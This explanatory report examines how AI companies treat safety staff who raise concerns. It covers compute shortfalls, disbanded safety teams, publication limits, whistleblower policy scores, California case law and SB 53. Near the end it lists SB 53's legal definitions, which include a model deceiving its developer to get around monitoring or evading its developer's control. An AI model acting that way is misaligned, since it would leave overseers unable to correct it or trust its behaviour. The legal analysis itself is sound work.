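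### Computing power that never arrives

AI safety research often means training and testing large models, so a team without enough specialised chips can't do much of it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team and publicly promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that. They said OpenAI's leaders also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets.

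Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and described an approach that emphasized testing models in development over theories about future ones.

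It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise of computing power, because nobody had defined its terms. If the company had 100 units of computing in July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units over four years, at 5 a year. But one of Kahn's sources said the wording allowed OpenAI to provide 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On that reading, OpenAI still had until 2027 to deliver when it dissolved the team. OpenAI also made the promise in a public announcement, and nobody has shown that it was part of any researcher's employment contract.

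The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to remove Altman. Another said it had existed from the start, in which case it can't have begun as retaliation for the vote. Kahn's sources also thought the team lost its only effective advocate when Sutskever stopped coming to work. A team without an effective advocate can get fewer chips even if nobody wants to punish it, especially when every other team wants them too.

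The closest legal precedent may be *Chuang v. University of California Davis* (2000), a federal case in which two research professors complained that the university had forced them to move their laboratory. The Ninth Circuit's *10.13 Civil Rights—Title VII—“Adverse Employment Action” in Disparate Treatment Cases* cites the ruling for the principle that removing or substantially interfering with work facilities can be an adverse action. Many alignment researchers depend on computing as a chemist depends on a laboratory. A researcher who reports a violation and then loses her own computing allocation, while her teammates keep theirs, would therefore have a decent argument, though the argument would be much weaker for a whole team that never received the computing it hoped for.

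A company can spend heavily on other safety work while leaving its safety researchers short of resources. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That money pays for monitoring models rather than for research into controlling future ones.

### Dissolved teams

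After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of Superalignment that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Kokotajlo, though critical of OpenAI, acknowledged that some of them could continue similar projects elsewhere in the company.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that studied how well the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work). Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced the decision together with his own departure. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes how his job had already shrunk. Senior policy staff hired by OpenAI had taken over parts of his earlier work on safety testing and current policy, and its new chief economist was taking over his economics researchers. Meyer suggested that this might have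 finally prompted him to leave, although Brundage did not give it as a reason. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent research, which suggests that it was not trying to silence him. Brundage hesitated to accept because the help might compromise his independence.

Rosie Campbell, a member of his team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the company let team members look for other jobs at OpenAI. She found none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But the case was about whether the company had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether it treated Campbell's team fairly.

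OpenAI broke up a third team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026. It moved the seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. This is a weaker example of lost safety work because descriptions of the team's purpose differ. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted a company description of that purpose as keeping AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", but Platformer described the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission. In a public post in October 2025, Achiam had criticised OpenAI for sending subpoenas to nonprofit groups, and he had said the post might put his career at risk. No public evidence connects it with the reorganisation a few months later.

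Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven. In a recording that later reached the press, vice-president John Montgomery told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He also said the work was not going away, because Microsoft was putting more of it inside the product teams. In March 2023 the company eliminated the remaining jobs during a round of 10,000 layoffs. It kept a central responsible AI office and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and across its product teams.

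That explanation may be true. A specialist who sits with the engineers can change a product while it is still being designed, whereas a separate ethics team may see it only a week before launch. Two teams may also be duplicating each other's work, or a company may decide that testing today's models will prevent more harm than theorising about later ones. But a specialist inside a product team usually answers to a manager whose success depends on shipping the product. Outsiders could judge the explanation better if companies published, for example, how many of the moved staff still worked on safety a year later and whether any of them could delay a release.

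### Why a reorganisation is hard to challenge

Courts give employers wide freedom to reorganise. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), a long-serving employee lost his job when Bechtel eliminated his unit and gave its work to another unit. The California Supreme Court rejected his age-discrimination claim and explained that an employer's real reasons need not be wise or correct as long as they are not discriminatory. A judge in a whistleblower case would probably be just as reluctant to decide whether an AI company needs a separate alignment team.

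Causation is even harder to prove. If three members of a 25-person team report a suspected violation and the company dissolves the team two months later, it has treated the 22 who reported nothing the same way, which suggests that the reports were not the reason. A manager could break up a whole team to silence three people, but the three would need evidence of it, such as a message complaining about them or a plan for the breakup dated the day after their report.

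The three employees who had reported might do better to sue over their later reassignment. If they got routine data cleaning while their 22 quiet colleagues got research jobs, the company would have to explain the difference. Each of the three could then argue that her new job was effectively a demotion. Reassignment to an equivalent job, with the same pay and prospects, would probably not be an adverse action, even if she hated the change.

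### Limits on what researchers may publish

A researcher who can't publish a warning loses influence outside the company, and often some standing in her profession. Brundage gave publication limits as one reason for leaving OpenAI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he accepted that a company may reasonably restrict some publications, but said the restrictions had become too much for him. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish.

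In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back strategically important ones for six months. One person said DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile, while someone close to the company said it did not block papers about security flaws. In December, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that the economist Tom Cunningham had left, warning that his team was drifting towards advocacy. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

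Companies have sound reasons to review papers. A paper on how a model could help someone make a pathogen may itself help someone do so, and a paper on training methods may help a competitor. Under the *Yanowitz* test, a single rejected paper is unlikely to be an adverse action. Repeated rejections could be, if publications count towards promotion. A rule that applies to every researcher is hard to challenge unless the company enforces it only against its critics.

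### Pressure to withdraw a warning

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested AI image generators on his own initiative. In late 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, an image model used in Microsoft's products. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. In December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately. He deleted it, and said the department never gave him the explanation it had promised.

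Jones described this in a January 2024 letter to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. Both companies replied that his technique had not bypassed their safety systems, and Microsoft said he should have used its internal channels so that it could test his findings before he went public. In March he told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, in a letter that Microsoft's own image tool produced violent and sexual pictures from harmless prompts. Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had criticised.

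California law would not ordinarily govern a dispute in Washington State, and under it an order to delete a post would probably not be an adverse action by itself. Jones kept his job when he complied. The legal position would change if a company disciplined an employee for refusing or made clear that her career depended on obeying, because the court in *Yanowitz* treated an implied threat of dismissal as part of the harm. California also forbids employers to enforce rules that stop staff from reporting suspected violations to the authorities. That ban would not obviously have covered Jones's LinkedIn post, which was public and addressed to another company's board, but it would cover a report like his letter to the attorney general if he reasonably suspected a violation.

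### Resigning in protest and being forced out

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from very large amounts of data. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Coxon later testified about AI risk at a New York City Council hearing. The council's speaker had invited him, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

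Some headlines called Coxon a whistleblower, but he has not publicly claimed that Anthropic punished him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Coxon gave up unvested equity by choosing to leave. He told Axios that he had left two months before it would vest (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). If Anthropic had dismissed him on the same day for a protected disclosure, he could have claimed the value of those shares.

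An employee who resigns can still sue as if she had been fired if her resignation counts as a constructive dismissal. California's highest court held in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994) that the employer must have deliberately created, or knowingly allowed, conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person in the employee's position would have felt compelled to quit. Turner had complained of wrongdoing at a brewery and later received a poor performance rating. He lost, partly because one bad rating did not make his job intolerable and partly because he had stayed for years after the events he complained of. The court added that illegal conduct in a workplace does not by itself make a job there intolerable.

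Showing that a resignation was forced is much harder than showing an adverse action. Leike's shortage of computing power would almost certainly not be enough, and neither would Campbell's lack of a suitable new post. Months of public humiliation, threats and impossible assignments might be. A researcher who resigns because she thinks her employer is endangering the world may be acting reasonably, but the legal test is whether her own working conditions forced her out. If the company has sidelined her but the job is still bearable, she can lose a claim for future pay by resigning. She may still be able to sue over the demotion or the lost resources.

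## How common retaliation is, and what the evidence can show

Nobody yet knows how often AI companies retaliate against employees who press for safeguards. The nine disputed departures since 2020 were from companies that together employ many thousands of people, and no leading AI developer publishes how many employees raised a concern or what happened to those employees. The evidence gives AI staff some reason to fear retaliation, but it is too limited to establish a pattern across the industry.

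### What AI staff say about their reporting channels

Most of the survey work comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit formerly called OAISIS that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It interviewed current and former employees and contractors of the leading companies. *AI Companies*, its open call to the industry, reports that a large share of them did not know about or did not understand their employer's internal reporting system. The group gives no sample size, question wording or percentage, so readers cannot tell how many people "a large share" represents.

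It also quotes from an anonymous survey in which one respondent expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", a fair description of sidelining. A former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken training on internal whistleblowing. These individual accounts are useful for deciding what to ask, but not for estimating how many people feel the same way.

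The AI Whistleblower Initiative and Coventry University are conducting a more careful survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. They do not appear to have published results. Respondents need not name their employer, and the organisers say they won't compare companies. This protects respondents, but the survey probably can't show whether one company is worse than another. Volunteers may also have more grievances than their colleagues, and the most frightened employees may not answer.

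Older evidence mostly covers employees' worries about safety. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found serious concern about safety among workers at leading AI companies. But workers can have such concerns and still feel free to voice them.

A company could measure directly whether its staff are afraid to raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, rates nine AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) sets a benchmark that at least 70% of staff should agree, in an anonymised survey, that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". No leading AI company appears to have published such a survey.

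### What the companies promise

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, last updated in January 2026, is more general. Both policies promise confidentiality, forbid retaliation, and protect employees who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong.

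The Future of Life Institute scored the nine companies on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. All marks in the table are out of 10.

| Company | Full policy public? | Overall | List of forbidden retaliation | Safety exception to confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | Protection for going to the media as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
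| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero can mean that the raters found no information, so it does not prove that a company lacks the protection. Google's high marks are also uncertain evidence, because they are based largely on its own questionnaire answers, which outsiders cannot check against a published policy. In a separate Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems, Google ranked in the bottom three, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

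Ratings can also differ because raters look for different things. xAI's safety framework says employees may report noncompliance anonymously "with protections from retaliation". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture based on such statements, while noting that they contained little detail. The Future of Life Institute wanted more detail and gave xAI 1 out of 10 for protecting whistleblowers.

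Some of the gaps bear directly on the known disputes. OpenAI received no marks for protecting employees who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, and Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to such organisations. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's reporting channels for running through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend it against a complaint. None of the nine companies earned a mark for watching for retaliation during the year after an investigation ends, although a manager could wait until then to retaliate.

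The institute's expert reviewers judged that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. But much of the evidence behind that judgement does not concern AI safeguards. It includes the cases of an Alibaba employee who reported a sexual assault and a Google saleswoman in London who reported that her manager had boasted to clients about sex. A tribunal judge later dismissed all of the saleswoman's claims. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, six days before Kim sued xAI and four months before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

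### The four "Right to Warn" requests

The June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* offers another standard for judging the companies. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, the only person to sign by name while still working at one of the companies. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Russell also sits on the panel that grades companies for the *AI Safety Index*.

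The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
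4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

No company appears to have adopted all four. Companies have made the most progress on the first. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, and dropped the policy after it became public in May 2024, as The Information reported. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements that July, but Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement clause against a former director who wrote a critical memoir.

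Anthropic and OpenAI have each done a different part of the second request. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for a system that lets investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other, but none for a separate channel for complaints about top executives. OpenAI got full marks for the separate channel and none for the messaging system. SB 53 now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, so companies can no longer claim much credit for having one.

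The third request is about culture, which a written policy can't establish. Google seems closest to meeting the fourth, with full marks for protecting staff who go to the media after other channels fail. But the exact terms would matter to a Google engineer deciding whether to call a reporter, and the public can't check whether they are as generous as the score suggests.

### Rates from other industries

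Employees exposed 27 of the frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They hid their identity in 10 of those cases. In 14 of the other 17 (82%), the employee was fired, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different duties.

That 82% is not a retaliation rate. One of the 14 was Weston Smith of HealthSouth, who received a 27-month sentence for his own part in the fraud. Another was the chief executive of the telecoms company ICG, who forced the firm to reveal its problems and then left within a month. The sample also includes only frauds serious enough to become public scandals, so it leaves out cases where a manager welcomed an accountant's report and corrected the books.

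Surveys of ordinary workers give a lower figure. The CFA Institute summarised a 2011 survey in which 45% of US workers had seen wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had faced retaliation. Of those who kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. In a workforce of 1,000, that would mean about 64 people who felt punished for reporting and about 72 who stayed silent at least partly out of fear and would not appear in a count of retaliation complaints.

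Success rates for official complaints are far lower still. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies from retaliation for reporting fraud. They complain first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly (2007) examined every decision from the Act's first three years. OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of 361 cases (3.6%), and administrative judges did so in 6 of 93 appeals (6.5%).

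Moberly found that OSHA turned down about two-thirds of the cases on legal grounds, such as a missed deadline or an employer the Act did not cover, without deciding whether the employer had retaliated. The judges were even stricter and rarely reached the question of cause, but when they did, employees won 56% of the time. The low success rate therefore shows how hard the law was to use, but is little evidence of how often employers retaliated. Congress has since doubled the 90-day deadline.

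The rate did not improve afterwards. OSHA upheld 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211 between 2002 and May 2011, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). OSHA's statistics for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the latest on its website in May 2026, cover 803 outcomes under the Act. OSHA upheld nine complaints, about 1%, and dismissed 466. Another 156 were settled, and employees withdrew the remaining 172 or moved them to federal court.

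If settlements count as successes, about one complaint in five succeeded. The US Government Accountability Office similarly found that about 19 to 21% of whistleblower complaints of all kinds closed in 2007 ended in the employee's favor, nearly always through a settlement. But a settlement is weak evidence of retaliation, since a company may pay a modest sum to avoid the greater cost of fighting the claim.

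None of these figures measures an AI researcher's own odds of retaliation. The 82% comes from people who exposed large frauds under their own names, and the 22% reflects what ordinary employees believed had happened to them. The 1% is how often an agency agreed that retaliation had occurred, under a statute that would not cover most warnings about AI.

### Why a count of known cases misleads

Press coverage exaggerates the problem in one respect, because reporters cover disputed exits but not the tester who reports a flaw, sees it fixed and gets promoted. Collections of cases have the same weakness. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource* presents 22 cases from AI and big technology companies, chosen from more than 70. In all six cases with named whistleblowers, some change at the company followed. One of the six still works for the company he criticised. Another, Lukasz Krupski,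 won two legal cases after raising safety concerns at Tesla, received about £10,000 and remains unemployed. These cases illustrate what can happen to a whistleblower, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens because they were selected.

Safety staff also lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. Suppose a company employs 200 safety researchers and dismisses eight of them in a year for poor work or broken rules. Raising concerns is part of their job, so all eight could truthfully say they had done so before they were dismissed, even if the company had retaliated against nobody.

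Other biases hide retaliation. Settlements usually bind both sides to silence, and a researcher who loses her project may never tell anyone outside the company. Fear also keeps some cases from arising. The other 16 cases in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection come from insiders who spoke to journalists anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026, and their employers can't punish them without identifying them. One of those insiders said OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT to compare news stories with internal messages and work out who had seen the leaked information. If so, other OpenAI employees have more reason to keep quiet.

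It is impossible to say which set of biases is larger, but the known cases do cluster by company. OpenAI accounts for five of the nine disputed departures and six of the 16 anonymous cases, and xAI accounts for another five of the anonymous cases. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported retaliation case at Anthropic between mid-2025 and June 2026. The evidence for a recurring problem at OpenAI is therefore stronger than the evidence for an industry-wide pattern, although reporters watch OpenAI more closely than most of its competitors.

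### What data would settle the matter

The most useful figure would compare employees who formally raised a safety concern in a given year with colleagues in similar jobs at the same company who raised none. It would show how many in each group had left, lost rank or lost resources two years later. If 15 of 100 critics had left involuntarily but only 5 of 100 others, ordinary turnover would be a poor explanation for the difference. Critics might still break information rules more often, so investigators would also need the company's disciplinary records.

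To measure how common retaliation is, an outside body would have to survey all staff, including former employees, and publish the response rate. It would also need the number of settlements and private arbitrations, even if the terms stayed secret. The number of internal reports alone would be weak evidence, because a company may receive few reports either when nothing is wrong or when employees are afraid to make them.

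The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AI safety teams are small, so two or three departures could greatly change a single company's figures, and the figures might identify the people involved. An auditor with access to personnel files at several companies could avoid both problems by combining their figures. In the 2026 *AI Safety Index*, none of the nine companies earned a mark for independent audits of its whistleblowing system.

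## Deciding whether a safety warning is protected in California

An employee who sues over a dismissal usually has to rely on a statute, though the company's whistleblowing policy may offer more protection than the law does. In California the main statute is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers every industry. Its latest amendment took effect in January 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has given some employees of AI companies additional protection. A dismissed employee can also bring a public-policy claim, which the courts created.

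### Who received the warning

Section 1102.5 protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient, listed in the text published by FindLaw:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation;
- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

Employees may report to any of these recipients without trying an internal channel first. A report to a manager counts even if the manager is the person breaking the law, as a federal appeals court held in *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services* (2022).

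A warning also counts as a disclosure if the manager already knows about the problem. The California Supreme Court decided this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), which Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Whistleblower Statute Protects Employees* (2023) summarises. A bartender at a nightclub in Orange County told the owner that she had not been paid for three shifts. He threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and dismissed her. The owner presumably already knew about the wages, but the court unanimously rejected the view, held in some earlier rulings, that nobody can "disclose" what the listener knows. Justice Liu wrote that disclosing can also mean bringing into view information to which the speaker tends to have special access.

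The ruling helps AI safety staff because many people at a company may read the same test results. If Dana's manager had ordered the team to skip the legally required test, he would already have known about it, but her email reporting it would still be a disclosure.

An employer also may not punish an employee because it believes she has made a protected report or may make one. If a company fires an engineer because it wrongly believes she tipped off the attorney general, she can sue. The same section protects an employee whose relative made the report, which could matter to couples who work at the same AI company. The protection for suspected reports does not cover an employee suspected of talking to a newspaper, because a newspaper is not a protected recipient.

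Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. An AI company might claim that its training methods, unreleased models and even evaluation results are trade secrets. An employee who emails her own manager can argue convincingly that she kept the information confidential, because it stayed among people entitled to see it. She takes more risk if she sends an agency a full description of how the company trained a model when two pages of test results would have revealed the violation.

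### What "reasonable cause to believe" requires

The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation, but that belief can be wrong. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb*, described in Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*, a worker complained about a pay disparity that he thought violated the Equal Pay Act. He later admitted that the disparity had nothing to do with sex, race or ethnicity. The jury awarded him $172,428 on three claims, but the trial judge threw out the whistleblower claim. The appeals court restored it because the evidence supported a finding that his mistake was reasonable.

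A reasonable mistake is protected only if it is about the law or the facts, rather than about what the company ought to do. Suppose a tester finds that a model refuses only 60% of dangerous requests. She is giving a professional opinion if she writes to her manager that 60% is too low, but if she writes that the company has told customers the figure is 95%, she is describing what may well be an illegal false statement.

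An employee's warning may be protected even if reporting problems is their whole job. In *Han v. Pfizer*, a federal judge in California rejected the company's argument that a compliance analyst's reports were unprotected because finding compliance risks was part of the work. Pfizer, which said it had dismissed the analyst for poor performance, still won without a trial, according to Proskauer's *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing*.

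### Chatterjee v. Google

Employers can often describe a safety warning as a disagreement between experts. Google tried this defence against Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager it dismissed in March 2022. Chatterjee had questioned the accuracy of a research result rather than the safety of a product, but safety staff make similar complaints about how their companies report test results.

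Chatterjee's team assessed the commercial prospects of Morpheus, a Google project that used AI to arrange the components of computer chips. In April 2020 Google researchers published a paper describing Morpheus's layouts as "superhuman or comparable". Chatterjee's lawyers say in Bohm Law Group's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) that his team then found commercial tools to be competitive with Morpheus. By their account, the researchers had customised Morpheus for each chip design but left the rival tools on default settings. Google was also discussing a $120 million cloud computing deal with the maker of one of those tools. Chatterjee came to believe that Google was deceiving that company and its own shareholders.

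He circulated the findings inside Google and complained of fraud. He says Google fired him after he said he would take the matter to the chief executive and the board. Google said it had "terminated" him "with cause", declined to elaborate and defended the research, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Another Firing Among Google's AI Brain Trust, and More Discord*.

Chatterjee sued in Santa Clara County, where Kim's case is now pending. Google argued that the dispute was "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". In a tentative ruling in July 2023, Judge Frederick Chung refused to throw out the whistleblower and wrongful-dismissal claims. Chung wrote that Google was assuming that internal personnel matters and disclosures of unlawful conduct are "always mutually exclusive", according to Bloomberg News' *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower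 Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Google could still contest the ruling at a hearing the next day, and no final decision on the merits appears to be public.

At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Chung did not find that Google had committed fraud or retaliated. The ruling does not bind other judges, but its reasoning would help a safety researcher whose company calls her warning a scientific dispute.

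Chung also found that Chatterjee had adequately alleged a refusal to take part in something illegal. His lawyers make the unusual argument that he refused to help deceive the other company when he circulated slides that recommended telling it that its tool was competitive. A tester who insists on reporting a model's true results could make the same argument, but because her claim would rest on a refusal, she would have to prove that hiding the results would actually have broken the law.

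Chatterjee may have difficulty proving actual fraud. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended the research, which they had led and published in *Nature*. They report that the journal investigated the criticisms and upheld the work in 2024. They also quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the whistleblower had said he "did not have evidence to support his suspicion of fraud". If a jury accepted that account, it might also decide that he lacked reasonable cause.

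Chatterjee's lawyers can answer with his team's experiments and with emails from September 2020. In one, Goldie wrote that it seemed "safest not to make claims either way" about how well Morpheus worked on other kinds of chip design. The lawyers present this as a plan to withhold information from a customer, but it could also be ordinary scientific caution. The journal's later verdict does not settle what Chatterjee could reasonably have believed when he complained.

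### Section 98.6 and the public-policy claim

Section 98.6 of the Labor Code mainly protects employees who assert their own rights under the code, for example by claiming unpaid wages. It also covers conduct protected by the chapter that contains section 1102.5, which is why Kim could add it to his lawsuit. For a safety warning, it adds little to the protection of section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a different chapter, so section 98.6 may not cover a warning that only SB 53 protects.

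The public-policy claim rests instead on *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), in which an employee said the oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix gasoline prices. The California Supreme Court let him sue for a civil wrong separate from any breach of contract. Courts have since limited which policies count. Glick lists four conditions: the policy must appear in a constitution, statute or regulation, benefit the public rather than just an individual, be well established by the time of the dismissal, and be substantial and fundamental.

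The California Supreme Court added regulations to the list in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), whose facts resemble an AI tester's position. Richard Green, an inspector at an aircraft-parts manufacturer, said the company dismissed him for objecting when it shipped parts that had failed inspection. No statute dealt with his exact complaint, but federal regulations on airline safety did. Five of the seven justices let his claim proceed. The majority explained that the regulations were "tethered to" statutes, because Congress had authorised them and they carried out its purpose. It also repeated an earlier warning that judges should not mistake their own preferences for public policy.

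An AI tester who objects to the release of a model that failed its safety tests is doing much what Green did, but regulators have written detailed rules for aircraft parts and very few for AI models. Industry standards and companies' voluntary promises are not regulations. SB 53 improves her position at the largest developers because it makes their published safety frameworks legally binding. Even without an AI statute, she could have a public-policy claim if she were dismissed for objecting to false safety claims made to customers. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) cites *Haney v. Aramark*, a 2004 decision in which an appeal court accepted discouraging fraud as a fundamental policy. She could not bring a public-policy claim while still employed, even if the company had badly sidelined her.

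### SB 53: which companies and employees it covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties. As of 26 January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. More companies have probably passed the computing threshold since, because new models tend to need more computing. The revenue test includes affiliates, so SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 probably made xAI a large developer too.

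The new protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death, injury or property loss results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
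- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that everyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of model weights. A court could read the definition that broadly, or limit it to the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow". Courts have had less than a year to interpret it, and the legislature had not amended it by June 2026.

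### What a covered employee may report

A covered employee can report either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The second is the important change because it covers dangers even when no law has been broken.

The transparency rules create new violations to report. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risks from its models. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who are not "covered" can also report these violations under section 1102.5.

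A catastrophic risk is defined by its size and its cause. Under the text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, it must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two results: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

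- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is about the incident's severity, and the definition sets no minimum probability. A small chance of 1,000 deaths could therefore qualify if the risk is material. Neither a near-certainty of 50 casualties nor two separate incidents with 40 casualties each could qualify. The definition also excludes information publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

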